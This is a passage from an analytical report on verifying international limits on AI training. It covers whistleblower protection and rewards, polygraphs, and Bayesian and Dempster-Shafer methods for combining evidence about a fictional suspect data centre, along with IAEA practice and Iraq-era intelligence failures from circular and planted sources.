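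During the visit, an employee could also read the parts of the company's declaration that concern their own work. Someone who had spent the spring training a model would notice if the company had declared that the chips they used were serving customers, even if they didn't know the training was illegal. Representatives of both sides would supervise the computer from where they couldn't see the screen. The employee would report only a discrepancy, which limits the risk to trade secrets.

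This arrangement is much better suited to detecting hidden workloads than hidden facilities, because the staff of a site that officially doesn't exist won't be on any list of visitors. Baker and colleagues propose checking the lists against publications and social media, and point out that an impostor could report the deception. A small, loyal team could still avoid detection.

### Legal protection

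Current law protects some AI whistleblowers, but mostly against retaliation by their employers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the largest models to retaliate against employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks who report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act. This definition would exclude the electrician. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. California's general whistleblower law covers other employees, but only if they report a suspected breach of the law, so it would help with covert training only once the limit had become part of domestic law. In the European Union, the general directive on whistleblowers was due to cover breaches of the AI Act from August 2026. A bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025 would protect AI workers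 nationally.

These laws would do little to protect an official who told an international verifier about a secret government project. Many countries would treat that as espionage. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's nuclear site at Dimona, gave a British newspaper photographs and a detailed description of its work. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome, and he spent 18 years in prison. Because of this risk, Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. An AI agreement could also oblige governments not to punish people for reporting to the verifier, though a government already breaking the agreement might break that promise too.

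### Rewards and false reports

Several proposals would pay informants, usually following the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. Wasil and colleagues describe a case in which three people revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch was misusing customers' money. The bank paid $415 million and the three received $83 million. A treaty violation might not produce a fine to share, so an AI verifier would need its own fund.

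Rewards encourage people to report wrongdoing. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) found that employees exposed 41 percent of the US corporate frauds it studied in healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim part of the money the government recovers, and 14 percent in industries where they usually can't. It found no evidence that stronger incentives led to more frivolous lawsuits. But bringing a lawsuit takes time and usually a lawyer, whereas sending a tip takes little effort. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year, and two people sent more than 14,000 of them.

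Protecting whistleblowers can have a similar effect even when they are offered no money. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020), in *Whistleblower Protection*, ran a laboratory experiment in which some participants played employees and others played prosecutors. When employees could get protection easily, they made more true reports and more false ones, and the false ones made prosecutors less willing to investigate. Requiring factual support for a claim reduced the problem.

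A reward weakens each tip as evidence if it increases false reports by a larger factor than true ones. Suppose it doubles the chance of a tip about a guilty building from 15 to 30 percent, but raises the rate for innocent buildings from 1 to 4 percent. The verifier will hear of twice as many violations, but each tip's likelihood ratio will fall from 15 to 7.5, and there will be about eight false tips a year to investigate instead of two. The reward may be worthwhile if tips are easy to check, but may not be if each check causes a diplomatic dispute.

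Baker and colleagues propose paying for an allegation only when somebody independently confirms it. This removes most, but not all, of the profit from lying. If the reward were $1 million and each of 200 buildings had a 1 percent chance of being guilty, naming one at random would be worth $10,000 on average. The verifier should therefore pay for information that helped to prove the case rather than just for a correct address.

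### Interviews and polygraphs

Inspectors can also question people who haven't volunteered anything. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a precedent by giving inspectors the right to interview staff at a site. Interviewers may learn most by asking several people separately about ordinary matters, such as which team used the chips in March. Colleagues who have agreed on a lie may not have settled all its details, although honest people also misremember dates. Scher suggests that an interviewed researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. That would protect the researcher from the inspectors, but it would do little to encourage anyone to accuse that government.

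Some officials will want to add a lie detector test. The polygraph records breathing, sweating, heart rate and blood pressure while a person answers questions. The CIA and the NSA require their staff to take it. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Research Council calculated what would happen if a hypothetical organisation used the polygraph to screen 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. The Council assumed a test slightly more accurate than was typical in the studies it had reviewed.

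| Setting of the test | Spies flagged | Spies missed | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive enough to catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
| Strict enough to spare most innocent people | 2 | 8 | 39 |

At the sensitive setting, the test flags 80 percent of spies and 16 percent of innocent people, so its likelihood ratio is 5. That would be useful evidence about someone already under strong suspicion. But in a workforce with one spy in a thousand, only about one in 200 of the people it flags is a spy. At the strict setting the figure is about one in 20, but most spies pass.

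A verifier that screened AI researchers for knowledge of a secret project would face the same problem. Scher acknowledges that scientists have not shown the polygraph to be reliable for screening, but argues that even a weak signal could prompt further investigation. At the sensitive setting, investigators would have to look into about 200 people for each one who was hiding something, and would still miss a fifth of the people they were looking for.

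Better lie detectors would help less than one might expect from their accuracy. Mulligan cites an AI system that told liars from truth-tellers with 98 percent accuracy in a laboratory, and expects it to do worse in the field. Even if it misjudged only 2 percent of liars and 2 percent of honest people, it would flag about 200 innocent employees along with the ten spies in a workforce of about 10,000. Scher would sponsor research into lie detection for use under an agreement. Baker and colleagues recommend against developing it, because governments could also use a reliable lie detector on their own citizens.

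## Combining the evidence into one probability

A verifier investigating the fictional building might have a satellite image, some sales records and an electrician's story, none of them conclusive. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that every verification tool is imperfect, so states often need combinations in which one tool covers another's weaknesses. The verifier then has to estimate how likely covert training is, given all the evidence together.

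### Bayes' rule in odds form

The usual method is Bayes' rule, named after Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century English clergyman. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = starting odds x likelihood ratio

If there are several independent pieces of evidence, the verifier multiplies by each ratio in turn.

All the numbers for the building are invented. Before combining the evidence, a second team of analysts reviews the first team's ratios. It looks at the images again and finds cooling equipment like the suspect's on a fifth of the innocent buildings, not a quarter. It also thinks gaps in the chip records, such as the 4,000 chips the three linked companies bought and never registered, are more common than the first team assumed. And it expects more mistaken tips, because newspapers have been writing about secret AI sites.

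| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if the charge is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling equipment in the image | 100% | 20% | 5 |
| Gap in the chip records | 20% | 5% | 4 |
| The electrician's report | 15% | 2.5% | 6 |

The starting probability was 1 percent, or odds of 1 to 99, so:

5 x 4 x 6 = 120

(1 / 99) x 120 = 120 / 99

120 / (120 + 99) = 0.55, or 55 percent

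Counting buildings gives the same answer. If there were 1,000 countries like this one, each with 200 candidate buildings, about 60 buildings used for covert training and 50 others would show all three signs.

The first team's ratios of 4, 10 and 21 multiply to 840, which would have made the charge 89 percent likely. Both sets of figures are defensible, and the teams agreed on what the evidence was.

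| Change | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 to 99 | 55% |
| Any one ratio halved | 60 to 99 | 38% |
| Any one ratio doubled | 240 to 99 | 71% |
| All three halved | 15 to 99 | 13% |
| All three doubled | 960 to 99 | 91% |
| Starting probability of 0.25% | 120 to 399 | 23% |
| Starting probability of 3% | 360 to 97 | 79% |

An error of a given factor has the same effect on the result whichever ratio it is in. The starting probability matters as much as the evidence, although investigators have usually spent the least time on it.

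Multiplying the likelihood ratios is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent given whether the building hosts covert training. For example, among buildings that do, those with visible cooling equipment must be no more likely than the rest to produce an informant, and the same must hold among buildings that don't. Sources that copy one another break this condition and need a separate correction, but the condition can also fail when every source is honest and none copies another.

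### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of what influences what, with a table of probabilities for each item in it. A small one for the building has three arrows:

- use of the building → cooling equipment in the image
- use of the building → gap in the chip records
- use of the building → the electrician's report

No arrow runs from the cooling equipment to the electrician, which means that they are related only through what the building is for. The calculation above allowed just two uses, covert training and everything else. But "everything else" includes hidden sites where smuggled chips serve paying customers, and such a site would produce all the same evidence. The network can list it separately:

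| Use of the building | Starting probability | Cooling equipment | Gap in chip records | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert training above the limit | 1% | 100% | 20% | 15% |
| Hidden AI site serving customers | 4% | 100% | 20% | 15% |
| Anything else | 95% | 17% | 4.4% | 2% |

Averaged over the two innocent rows, the chances of seeing each piece of evidence are still about 20, 5 and 2.5 percent, so each likelihood ratio on its own is almost unchanged. To combine them, the verifier multiplies across each row:

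- covert training: 0.01 x 1 x 0.20 x 0.15 = 0.00030
- serving customers: 0.04 x 1 x 0.20 x 0.15 = 0.00120
- anything else: 0.95 x 0.17 x 0.044 x 0.02 = 0.00014

The total is 0.00164, and covert training makes up 18 percent of it. Adding one row lowered the probability from 55 percent. The evidence makes it 91 percent likely that the building contains AI chips, but it doesn't distinguish training from serving customers. The 55 percent is therefore right only if hidden sites that serve customers are very rare.

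*Constrained Bayesian Networks* (Beaumont and Huth, 2017) presents a much larger network for a nuclear inspection between two fictional countries. It builds on a design by researchers at AWE, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads. The host country presents a closed box and declares that it contains a nuclear weapon. The inspectors may not look inside, so they use a detector that shows a green light if it picks up plutonium with the agreed mix of isotopes, and red otherwise. The host supplies a pool of these detectors. The inspectors choose one or two for the measurement and take others away to check for tampering, but they may never examine the ones they used, because those could hold secret information about the weapon.

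The network's "Is the Host cheating?" node connects the number of rigged detectors, the chance that the inspectors pick one to examine, their skill at spotting tampering, and the possibility that the box contains plutonium but no weapon. The detector's error rates come from experiments with a device that Britain and Norway built. Beaumont and Huth admit that some of the other probabilities are somewhat arbitrary.

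They replace the doubtful numbers with unknowns and have a computer find the highest and lowest results that any permitted values could produce. When they did this for the host's choice of cheating method, the overall chance that the inspectors would find tampering ranged from practically zero to just under 20 percent. The chance is near zero if a cheating host would rely entirely on substitute plutonium and leave the detectors alone. Finding no tampering with the detectors would therefore be very weak evidence that the host was honest.

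Building a network makes people write down assumptions that simple multiplication leaves out, and Beaumont and Huth think diplomats could follow the diagram. Filling in the probabilities is harder, because some tables in their inspection model have thousands of entries, and a verifier of AI agreements would have hardly any past cases to estimate them from. A network can also be wrong because it includes only the explanations that somebody thought of.

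### Evidence that nobody found

Failing to find something is also evidence, and it has a likelihood ratio of its own:

(1 - detection rate) / (1 - false-alarm rate)

If no informant had come forward about the building within the year, the ratio would have been 0.85 divided by 0.975, or 0.87. Taken alone, that would lower the starting probability only from 1 percent to 0.9 percent, because most secret sites would have no informant either.

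A power meter is a source that probably would have spoken. Against the strongest concealment that Kimpson and colleagues simulated, a full day's readings still revealed 87 percent of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. A day without an alarm therefore has a ratio of 0.13 divided by 0.999, or about 0.13, and would bring the building down from 55 percent to 14 percent. (This assumes that the site doesn't smooth its power draw.)

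The detection rate must be the rate for the search actually made. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI's catalogue of large AI data centres covers sites with about 15 percent of the world's AI chips, so a small building's absence from it is no evidence of innocence. A search of the electricity grid is better, but would miss a site that generated its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts and notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce that much.

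The timing of surveillance can matter more than the quality of the sensor. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a seabed data centre could support a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents, though maintenance would be very difficult. Its owner might be able to hide it completely once it was running. Satellites would be much more likely to catch the construction, if somebody was watching the fabrication yards and cable-laying ships. Suppose that watching the yards and ships would reveal 80 percent of such projects and that images of the finished site would reveal 10 percent, with no false alarms (both figures are invented). Seeing nothing would then divide the odds that such a project exists by 5 during construction, but only by about 1.1 afterwards.

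Iraq's nuclear programme shows that finding nothing is stronger evidence when inspectors have looked in the right places. Rockwood, a lawyer at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) from 1985 to 2013, explains in *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* that until 1991 the agency mostly checked the material and sites that countries declared. Its inspectors had found nothing seriously wrong in Iraq, but they had not looked where the secret programme was. By 2003 the agency had searched the country for signs of a revived programme and found none. It told the UN Security Council that nobody could prove a negative, but that after this search it could be highly confident that Iraq had not restarted its weapons work, which turned out to be correct.

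Analysts also have to record searches that found nothing, which people tend to leave out. Suppose the team investigating the building also looked for six other signs, such as job advertisements or deliveries of fast networking equipment, and each sign appears at 20 percent of guilty sites and hardly ever elsewhere. Finding none of the six multiplies the odds by 0.8 six times, or by 0.26 in total, and lowers the probability from 55 percent to 24 percent. A report that listed only the three positive findings would therefore give more than double the correct probability, even if everything in it were accurate.

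### Dempster-Shafer theory

With Bayes' rule, the verifier has to divide 100 percent of the probability between guilt and innocence, even when it knows almost nothing. Dempster-Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, lets the verifier leave some of that 100 percent unassigned.

Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the electrician knew what he was talking about. If he did, the building is used for training. If he didn't, his story is no evidence either way. The theory assigns 0.6 to "training", 0.4 to "training or not", and nothing to "not training", because he gave no reason to think the building isn't used for training. The verifier would report a belief of 60 percent and a plausibility of 100 percent, meaning that the evidence gives 60 percent support to the claim of training and none to its denial. An ordinary probability of 60 percent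 would seem to imply 40 percent support for the denial.

To combine two sources, the verifier multiplies each weight from one source by each weight from the other and assigns the product to the explanations that both allow. The verifier then discards the products for which the sources contradict each other and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1. Lotfi Zadeh, a computer scientist at Berkeley, showed in 1979 that this can go badly wrong. His example had two doctors disagreeing about a diagnosis, but the same problem arises when two analysts disagree about a building. Suppose one is 99 percent sure that it is a cryptocurrency mine, the other is 99 percent sure that it is a scientific computing centre, and both give the remaining 1 percent to covert training. Covert training is the only explanation that both allow, so the method gives it a probability of 100 percent, even though both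 analysts considered it very unlikely.

- mine and science: 0.99 x 0.99 = 0.9801, contradictory
- mine and training: 0.99 x 0.01 = 0.0099, contradictory
- training and science: 0.01 x 0.99 = 0.0099, contradictory
- training and training: 0.01 x 0.01 = 0.0001

Only the last product remains, and scaling it up to 1 makes covert training certain, even though both analysts thought it very unlikely.

Defenders of the theory reply that the inputs caused the absurd result. Each analyst gave the other's explanation a probability of exactly zero, so training was the only explanation neither had ruled out. Ordinary multiplication of their probabilities, followed by rescaling, would produce the same result. If each analyst instead sets aside 10 percent for the possibility of being completely wrong, the combined figure for training is 1 percent, with 47 percent each for the mine and the science centre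 and 5 percent unassigned. This more sensible result suggests that nobody should enter a zero and that the verifier should report how much probability it discarded because the analysts' conclusions conflicted. In Zadeh's original example that was 99.99 percent, which should have made it clear that at least one analyst was badly mistaken.

For covert training, the larger drawback is that the theory doesn't require a starting probability. The 60 percent belief that comes from the electrician takes no account of how few buildings on the list are likely to be guilty. If the verifier adds the 1 percent starting probability as another source, the combined belief drops to 2.5 percent. The theory describes well how much a single source leaves open, but it is a poor basis for an accusation unless somebody includes the starting probability.

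### Pooling experts' probabilities

Experts will often disagree about the same evidence. Suppose one puts the charge at 1 percent and another at 60 percent. The plain average is 30.5 percent. The verifier could also average in terms of odds, by multiplying the two sets of odds and taking the square root:

square root of ((1 / 99) x (60 / 40)) = 0.12, or a probability of 11 percent

The odds method gives more weight to an expert who is nearly certain. This helps if the expert has a good reason, but is dangerous otherwise, because a single estimate of zero would make the whole group's answer zero. A plain average prevents any one expert from overriding the rest, but it gives a middling figure even when one expert knows something decisive.

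Pooling reduces individual errors, as it did for the intelligence analysts whom Mandel and colleagues tested. But either kind of average fails badly when the experts have seen different evidence. For example, suppose three specialists each start from 1 percent and look at a different item. The imagery specialist arrives at 4.8 percent, the customs specialist at 3.9 percent and the officer who interviewed the electrician at 5.7 percent. Their average is 4.8 percent, but the correct probability is 55 percent if the three items are independent.

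Forecasting researchers sometimes correct for this problem by moving the average further from 50 percent. For a rare event like covert training, that would make matters worse by pushing 4.8 percent towards zero. It is safer to have several experts estimate each likelihood ratio separately, average their estimates of that ratio, and then multiply the averaged ratios. This also shows whether the experts disagree about the image, the sales records or the electrician.

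### How the IAEA assesses a whole state

The IAEA has been combining very different kinds of evidence about whole countries since the 1990s. Its published procedure ends in a judgement rather than a probability that the country is cheating.

The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) divides the evidence into what the state declares, what the agency learns from its own inspections and laboratories, and everything else, including scientific papers, trade data, satellite images and information from other governments. Declarations make up the largest share, with around 700,000 entries in nuclear accounts every year, and information from third parties makes up a very small one.

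Much of the work is checking whether records agree. Staff compare one country's exports with another's imports. They also compare a state's declared stock of depleted uranium with a directory of radiotherapy centres, because some medical equipment uses the metal as shielding.

Each state has its own evaluation group of specialists who assess all of this together. If something doesn't fit, the agency first asks the state to explain it and may then send inspectors. The group writes a report, which goes through several internal reviews before the director general presents the conclusions to the governing board. The agency reaches a favourable conclusion when it has done all the checks it considers necessary and found nothing it judges to be a concern.

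This argument relies on missing evidence, so its strength depends on how thorough the search was. The agency gives its strongest verdict, called the broader conclusion, when it is satisfied that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use, including any that the country might not have declared. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the agency reached this verdict for 75 states in its report for 2025 and was still evaluating another 63 that had the necessary agreements. It draws no conclusion where it can't look. In 2025, for example, it drew none about material that Iran had previously declared at several sites. It also draws none for states that still have an old form of agreement that gives it no right to carry out checks, of which there were 13 in June 2025.

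The IAEA does use numbers to decide how hard to look. At declared sites, it plans inspections to have a 90, 50 or 20 percent chance of detecting a diversion, depending on the material and the purpose of the inspection. In 2014 it described the effort needed to find undeclared activities only in general terms. Its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes a more systematic procedure, in which staff list the routes by which a state could obtain material for a bomb and estimate how long each would take. Routes that would take two years or less, or involve more sensitive material, get more attention. By mid-2025 the agency had applied the procedure to 45 states.

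### Complaints of bias and secrecy

Under the older system, the amount of checking depended on how much nuclear material and what kinds of plant a state had, so two states with the same facilities got the same inspections. Berdennikov (2014), in *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, called the new approach "prone to politicization". He objected that states had to trust the agency's staff to choose which outside information to believe, and that foreign intelligence services might feed the agency false allegations or use its inspectors to check their own reports. He also thought two of the six factors the agency uses to distinguish between states were subjective, including how well a state cooperates. Russia wanted the agency to disclose the origin of any information it had not gathered itself and to defend that information openly before the board.

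Rockwood notes that Russia had supported the earlier reforms and, as a nuclear-weapon state, isn't subject to that kind of agreement. But other countries shared some of Russia's worries, and Rockwood accepts that the agency had seemed less than transparent. The Carnegie Endowment (2014), an American think tank, wrote that Russia had asked good questions and that the agency had to answer them.

States had raised similar concerns since 2012, and the IAEA tried to answer them in its August 2014 document, two months before Berdennikov spoke. The agency wrote that it never acts on a single piece of information without thorough analysis, that it had found some third-party information not to be credible, and that working in groups with structured methods limits individual bias. In response to concerns about discrimination, the IAEA says that it applies the same rules to every state and that the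 results differ because states have different technical abilities and agreements.

That is a good answer to the charge of discrimination, provided staff apply the rules as written, but a weaker one to the charge of secrecy. A government can learn which kinds of evidence the agency considers and who reviews the conclusion, but not how much weight the agency gave a particular tip. The agency can hardly publish the tip, because the country that supplied it would stop sharing them.

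An AI agreement might not have a neutral body to make such judgements. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, with James McKeon, 2026) points out that AI researchers often conflate two models of nuclear verification. The IAEA checks that a country's civilian programme is civilian, whereas in an arms control treaty each party judges for itself whether the other is complying. In an agreement of the second kind, the United States and China would each combine the evidence in their own way, so they could honestly reach probabilities of 18 percent and 89 percent for the same building.

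### Are the numbers falsely precise?

The 55 percent looks like a measurement, but every figure behind it is somebody's guess. Some fields have better figures. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) describes how the organisation that monitors nuclear tests combines seismic, sound and radiation data to tell explosions from earthquakes. Because earthquakes happen every day, the organisation can count how often its methods are wrong. Nobody can count errors this way for secret data centres. A minister may also remember the 55 percent and forget the table showing that it could be 13 or 91.

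Officials who avoid numbers still have to decide how much an informant's story counts against a search that found nothing, and they do it in their heads, where nobody can check it. A written ratio gives the accused government something specific to dispute, which a statement that the charge is "likely" in the verifier's judgement does not. If the government can show that 10 percent of innocent buildings have a similar gap in their chip records, not 5 percent, the ratio falls from 4 to 2 and the probability from 55 to 38 percent.

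The objection therefore justifies reporting a range, as Beaumont and Huth do, but not leaving the numbers out. Writing the numbers down also makes it easier to notice when fear has inflated the estimates. Panda warns against worst-case thinking in verification, and an analyst who dreads missing a dangerous training run may raise every ratio a little to be safe. If three ratios each go up by half, the odds more than triple. The severity of a possible violation should affect how the verifier responds, but not its estimate of whether the violation happened.

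Even rough numbers can show what to investigate next. Baker and colleagues expect satellite images and public reports to be especially useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites. For the fictional building, one more test could be more informative than all the evidence so far. If a meter on its supply line ran for a day without raising an alarm, the probability would fall from 55 percent to about 14 percent. An alarm would raise it to about 95 percent, even allowing a 5 percent chance that an innocent building contained machinery with a similar rhythm.

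## Sources that are correlated, circular or planted

The 55 percent estimate for the fictional building is right only if the satellite image, the chip records and the electrician's report are independent. If two of them depend on each other, the verifier has counted some of the evidence twice.

### How evidence comes to be dependent

Several reports can have one origin. Suppose an informant tells his story to two governments and each passes it to the verifier without naming him. The verifier then has two reports from one witness. If the governments also share the story with each other, each may later cite the other as confirmation, which is known as circular reporting. Even the top NATO grade for information, "confirmed by other sources", is then no evidence of independent confirmation.

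Different types of evidence can share an origin too. *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Butler, Chilcot and colleagues, 2004), a British inquiry into the intelligence on Iraq, gives an example in which an agent reports that a factory has started work and a satellite image shows trucks moving around it. The image seems to confirm the report, but the agent may have seen only the trucks.

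Sensors can also be wrong together because the same innocent cause fools them all. An alarm from a power meter at the fictional building would have a likelihood ratio of 16, allowing a 5 percent chance that an innocent building contains machinery with a rhythm like that of training. Suppose the verifier installs a second meter from another manufacturer and gets another alarm. Multiplying 16 by 16 gives 256, but any machinery that set off one meter would set off the other:

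0.95 x 0.01 x 0.01 + 0.05 x 1 x 1 = 0.0501

(0.96 x 0.96) / 0.0501 = 18

The second alarm raises the ratio only from 16 to 18. However many meters the verifier installs, the ratio can't exceed 20, because one innocent building in 20 would set off all of them.

Finally, analysts can share an assumption. Averaging their estimates cancels out individual mistakes, but not a mistake they all make. Statisticians describe how closely two people's errors move together with a correlation, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If ten analysts are equally accurate and the correlation between any two is 0.5, their average is only as good as that of this many independent analysts:

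10 / (1 + 9 x 0.5) = 1.8

### The ratio of a second item, given the first

To correct for dependence, the verifier asks how much the second item adds once it already has the first:

combined ratio = (ratio of the first item) x (ratio of the second item, given the first)

The last term is itself one probability divided by another:

P(second item, if the charge is true and the first item has appeared) / P(second item, if the charge is false and the first item has appeared)

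If two items of evidence are independent, their likelihood ratios can be multiplied. If the second is a copy of the first, then once the first exists, the copy will turn up whether or not the charge is true, so its ratio is 1 and it adds nothing. Most real cases fall between these two.

In the fictional case, the verifier now asks where its evidence came from. The distributor's sales records reached the verifier through a broker who had arranged the purchases. The electrician saw servers in the building himself, but the same broker got him the job and told him they were training an enormous model. The broker may be telling the truth, but if he had made the story up, he would probably still have told it to several people.

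The analysts estimate that once records like these have appeared, a report like the electrician's will follow 60 percent of the time if the charge is true and 40 percent of the time if it is false. (These numbers are invented, like the others.)

| Evidence | Chance if the charge is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in the chip records | 20% | 5% | 4 |
| Report, given the gap | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
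| Both | 12% | 2% | 6 |

The pair therefore has a ratio of 6, not 24, whichever source the verifier considers first. If the verifier starts with the report, the report has its full ratio of 6 and the records add nothing, because 80 percent of buildings with such a report also have the gap, whether they are guilty or innocent.

The cooling equipment in the image doesn't depend on the broker, so it keeps its ratio of 5:

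5 x 6 = 30

(1 / 99) x 30 = 30 / 99

30 / (30 + 99) = 0.23, or 23 percent

The probability that the charge is true has fallen from 55 to 23 percent, although nobody has withdrawn any evidence. Both figures assume that hidden sites serving paying customers are very rare. If the verifier had suspected a connection between the two sources but been unable to establish it, it should have reported a range of 23 to 55 percent.

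### Curveball and the sources that seemed to confirm him

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies concluded in a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint judgement, that Iraq had biological weapons, had resumed making chemical weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded the following March, and the inspectors who then searched the country found that all three conclusions were wrong. *Case Study* (Silberman, Robb and colleagues, 2005), the Iraq chapter of a presidential commission's report, traced the errors to their sources.

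The case that Iraq had biological weapons depended mainly on Curveball, an Iraqi chemical engineer who described mobile laboratories for making them. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and passed the results to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which sent out almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001. The agency didn't try to check whether he was reliable, because the branch responsible considered itself only a "conduit". The foreign service wouldn't let American officers interview him.

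Three other people supplied one report each, and the estimate attributed its conclusion to multiple sources. The Defense Intelligence Agency had declared one of them a fabricator in May 2002 but hadn't withdrawn his report, and analysts began using it again two months later. Another took back his story after the war. American agencies never learned who had given the third source the information.

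A warning attached to the fabricator's original report would have kept the report out of both the estimate and Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the UN Security Council in February 2003. Powell's claim that Iraq had biological weapons relied mainly on information the CIA had obtained indirectly from Curveball, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington.

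CIA analysts thought satellite images supported Curveball because they showed some buildings where he had said they were. A CIA officer who doubted him objected that this proved only that he had been there. People who invent a story about a real place usually get the buildings right, so such details are nearly as likely in a false story as in a true one.

In 2001 two foreign services noticed a detail in the images that contradicted him: a wall across the route he said the mobile laboratories took. This was a good test of his story, but the analysts set it aside, speculating that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive satellites. In the autumn of 2002 a representative of the service handling him told a CIA official that the source might be a fabricator. The commission found no evidence that the CIA's leaders passed these doubts on to Powell.

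Curveball claimed to have been present at a 1998 accident that killed 12 workers, but after the war, family members and travel records showed that he had been abroad at the time. When the CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, he couldn't explain the wall. The travel records might have been hard to get before the war, but the images of the wall were already available.

British intelligence also relied on a source it couldn't question for information about mobile laboratories. Butler and colleagues concluded that with direct access, it would have reported the source's claims correctly and wouldn't have had its main evidence that Iraq had recently made stocks of biological agents.

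### The aluminium tubes

The nuclear case depended mainly on high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy in 2001. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The US Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, which specialises in conventional weapons, thought they were poor material for rockets, and this apparent second opinion made the CIA more confident. But the centre's two main rocket analysts didn't know the dimensions of Iraq's 81-millimetre rocket. The tubes in that rocket had exactly the same dimensions, including wall thickness, and were made of the same type of aluminium as the ones Iraq was trying to buy.

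Checking the rocket's specifications would have exposed the error. The Department of Energy, the government's main source of nuclear expertise, had published the rocket's dimensions in August 2001. A year later a CIA officer suggested obtaining the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The CIA declined because it had already decided the tubes were for centrifuges.

When Iraq explained that the tubes were for rockets, some analysts called this a cover story and treated it as further evidence of a nuclear programme. But if a denial makes the charge more likely, an admission would have to make it less likely, which is absurd. Guilty and innocent governments would both deny the charge, so a denial should have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

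The agencies also appeared to agree more than they did. The CIA said that without the tubes, it wouldn't have concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Department of Energy thought the tubes were for rockets, but accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including reports that Iraq was seeking uranium from Niger. The CIA gave those reports little weight. The two agencies counted as two votes for the same conclusion, although each doubted evidence the other relied on. An Energy Department analyst later told the Silberman-Robb commission that the department hadn't wanted to say before the war that Iraq wasn't rebuilding the programme.

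In Britain, Butler and colleagues found that the intelligence assessments were suitably cautious about the tubes. But the government's public dossier didn't mention that the tubes would need substantial re-engineering to work in a centrifuge.

### Earlier judgements reused as evidence

The commission uses "layering" to mean building one judgement on another without carrying the uncertainty forward. The main evidence that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons was satellite photographs of a type of tanker truck at ammunition depots. Iraq had used such trucks to move chemical weapons in the 1980s. Analysts reasoned that the trucks were carrying chemical weapons again, that there were enough trucks to show that the army already had the weapons, and that Iraq must therefore have made more within the past year. The agencies expressed high confidence, but if each of these three steps were 80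 percent likely given the one before, the chance that all three were true would be only 51 percent.

The analysts also believed that truck movements had increased since March 2002. American satellites began photographing the suspect sites more often that month, so they would have recorded more trucks even if the number on the roads had stayed the same. Analysts could have checked this by comparing only sites that the satellites had already been photographing regularly. After the war, imagery specialists re-examined one of the most suspicious depots and concluded that the activity there was ordinary maintenance and supply work.

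Layering also spread Curveball's influence. A senior analyst told the commission that the chemical weapons specialists had increasingly thought Iraq had little left, until Curveball's reports about biological weapons pushed them the other way. His reports therefore supported two apparently separate conclusions. If analysts had reassessed the chemical case without those reports, they would have seen how much of the confidence came from them.

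A verifier could make the same mistake with AI. In the fictional country, each building's starting probability depends partly on a 20 percent chance that a secret programme exists. Suppose evidence about one building leads the verifier to raise that chance to 40 percent. This doubles the starting probability for every building on the list, including the one that prompted the change. If the verifier then applies the same evidence to that building's doubled starting probability, it counts the evidence twice.

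### Planted evidence

Someone may also fabricate evidence to deceive the verifier. Before the D-Day landings of 1944, as Butler and colleagues recall, the Allies used many sources at once to mislead the German high command about where they would land, and the sources agreed because the same people were behind them.

The American reports about uranium from Niger were based on forged documents. A foreign intelligence service had given the CIA three reports, one of which contained the supposed text of a sales agreement. In October 2002, an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome a set of documents about the deal. The State Department's intelligence bureau soon seriously doubted them, but the CIA didn't examine them properly for months. When the International Atomic Energy Agency received copies, it immediately identified them as forgeries. They had forged signatures and wrong official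 titles, and one gave the wrong weekday for a meeting, listing Friday, July 7, 2000 as a Wednesday.

The British government had also said that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa. Butler and colleagues considered the claim credible because it was based on several other sources and the government didn't have the forged documents when it made its assessment. That is a valid defence because it depends on where the evidence came from, although post-war inspectors found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991.

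The best-documented example of false clues pointing investigators to a particular culprit comes from a cyberattack. In February 2018, malicious software later named Olympic Destroyer struck the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*, published on Securelist by the security company Kaspersky, describes how the software shut down display monitors, Wi-Fi and the Olympics website before the opening ceremony.

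Researchers soon found pieces of code that resembled the work of several hacking groups. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018), published within days of the attack, warned that the mixture might be a deliberate attempt to confuse investigators.

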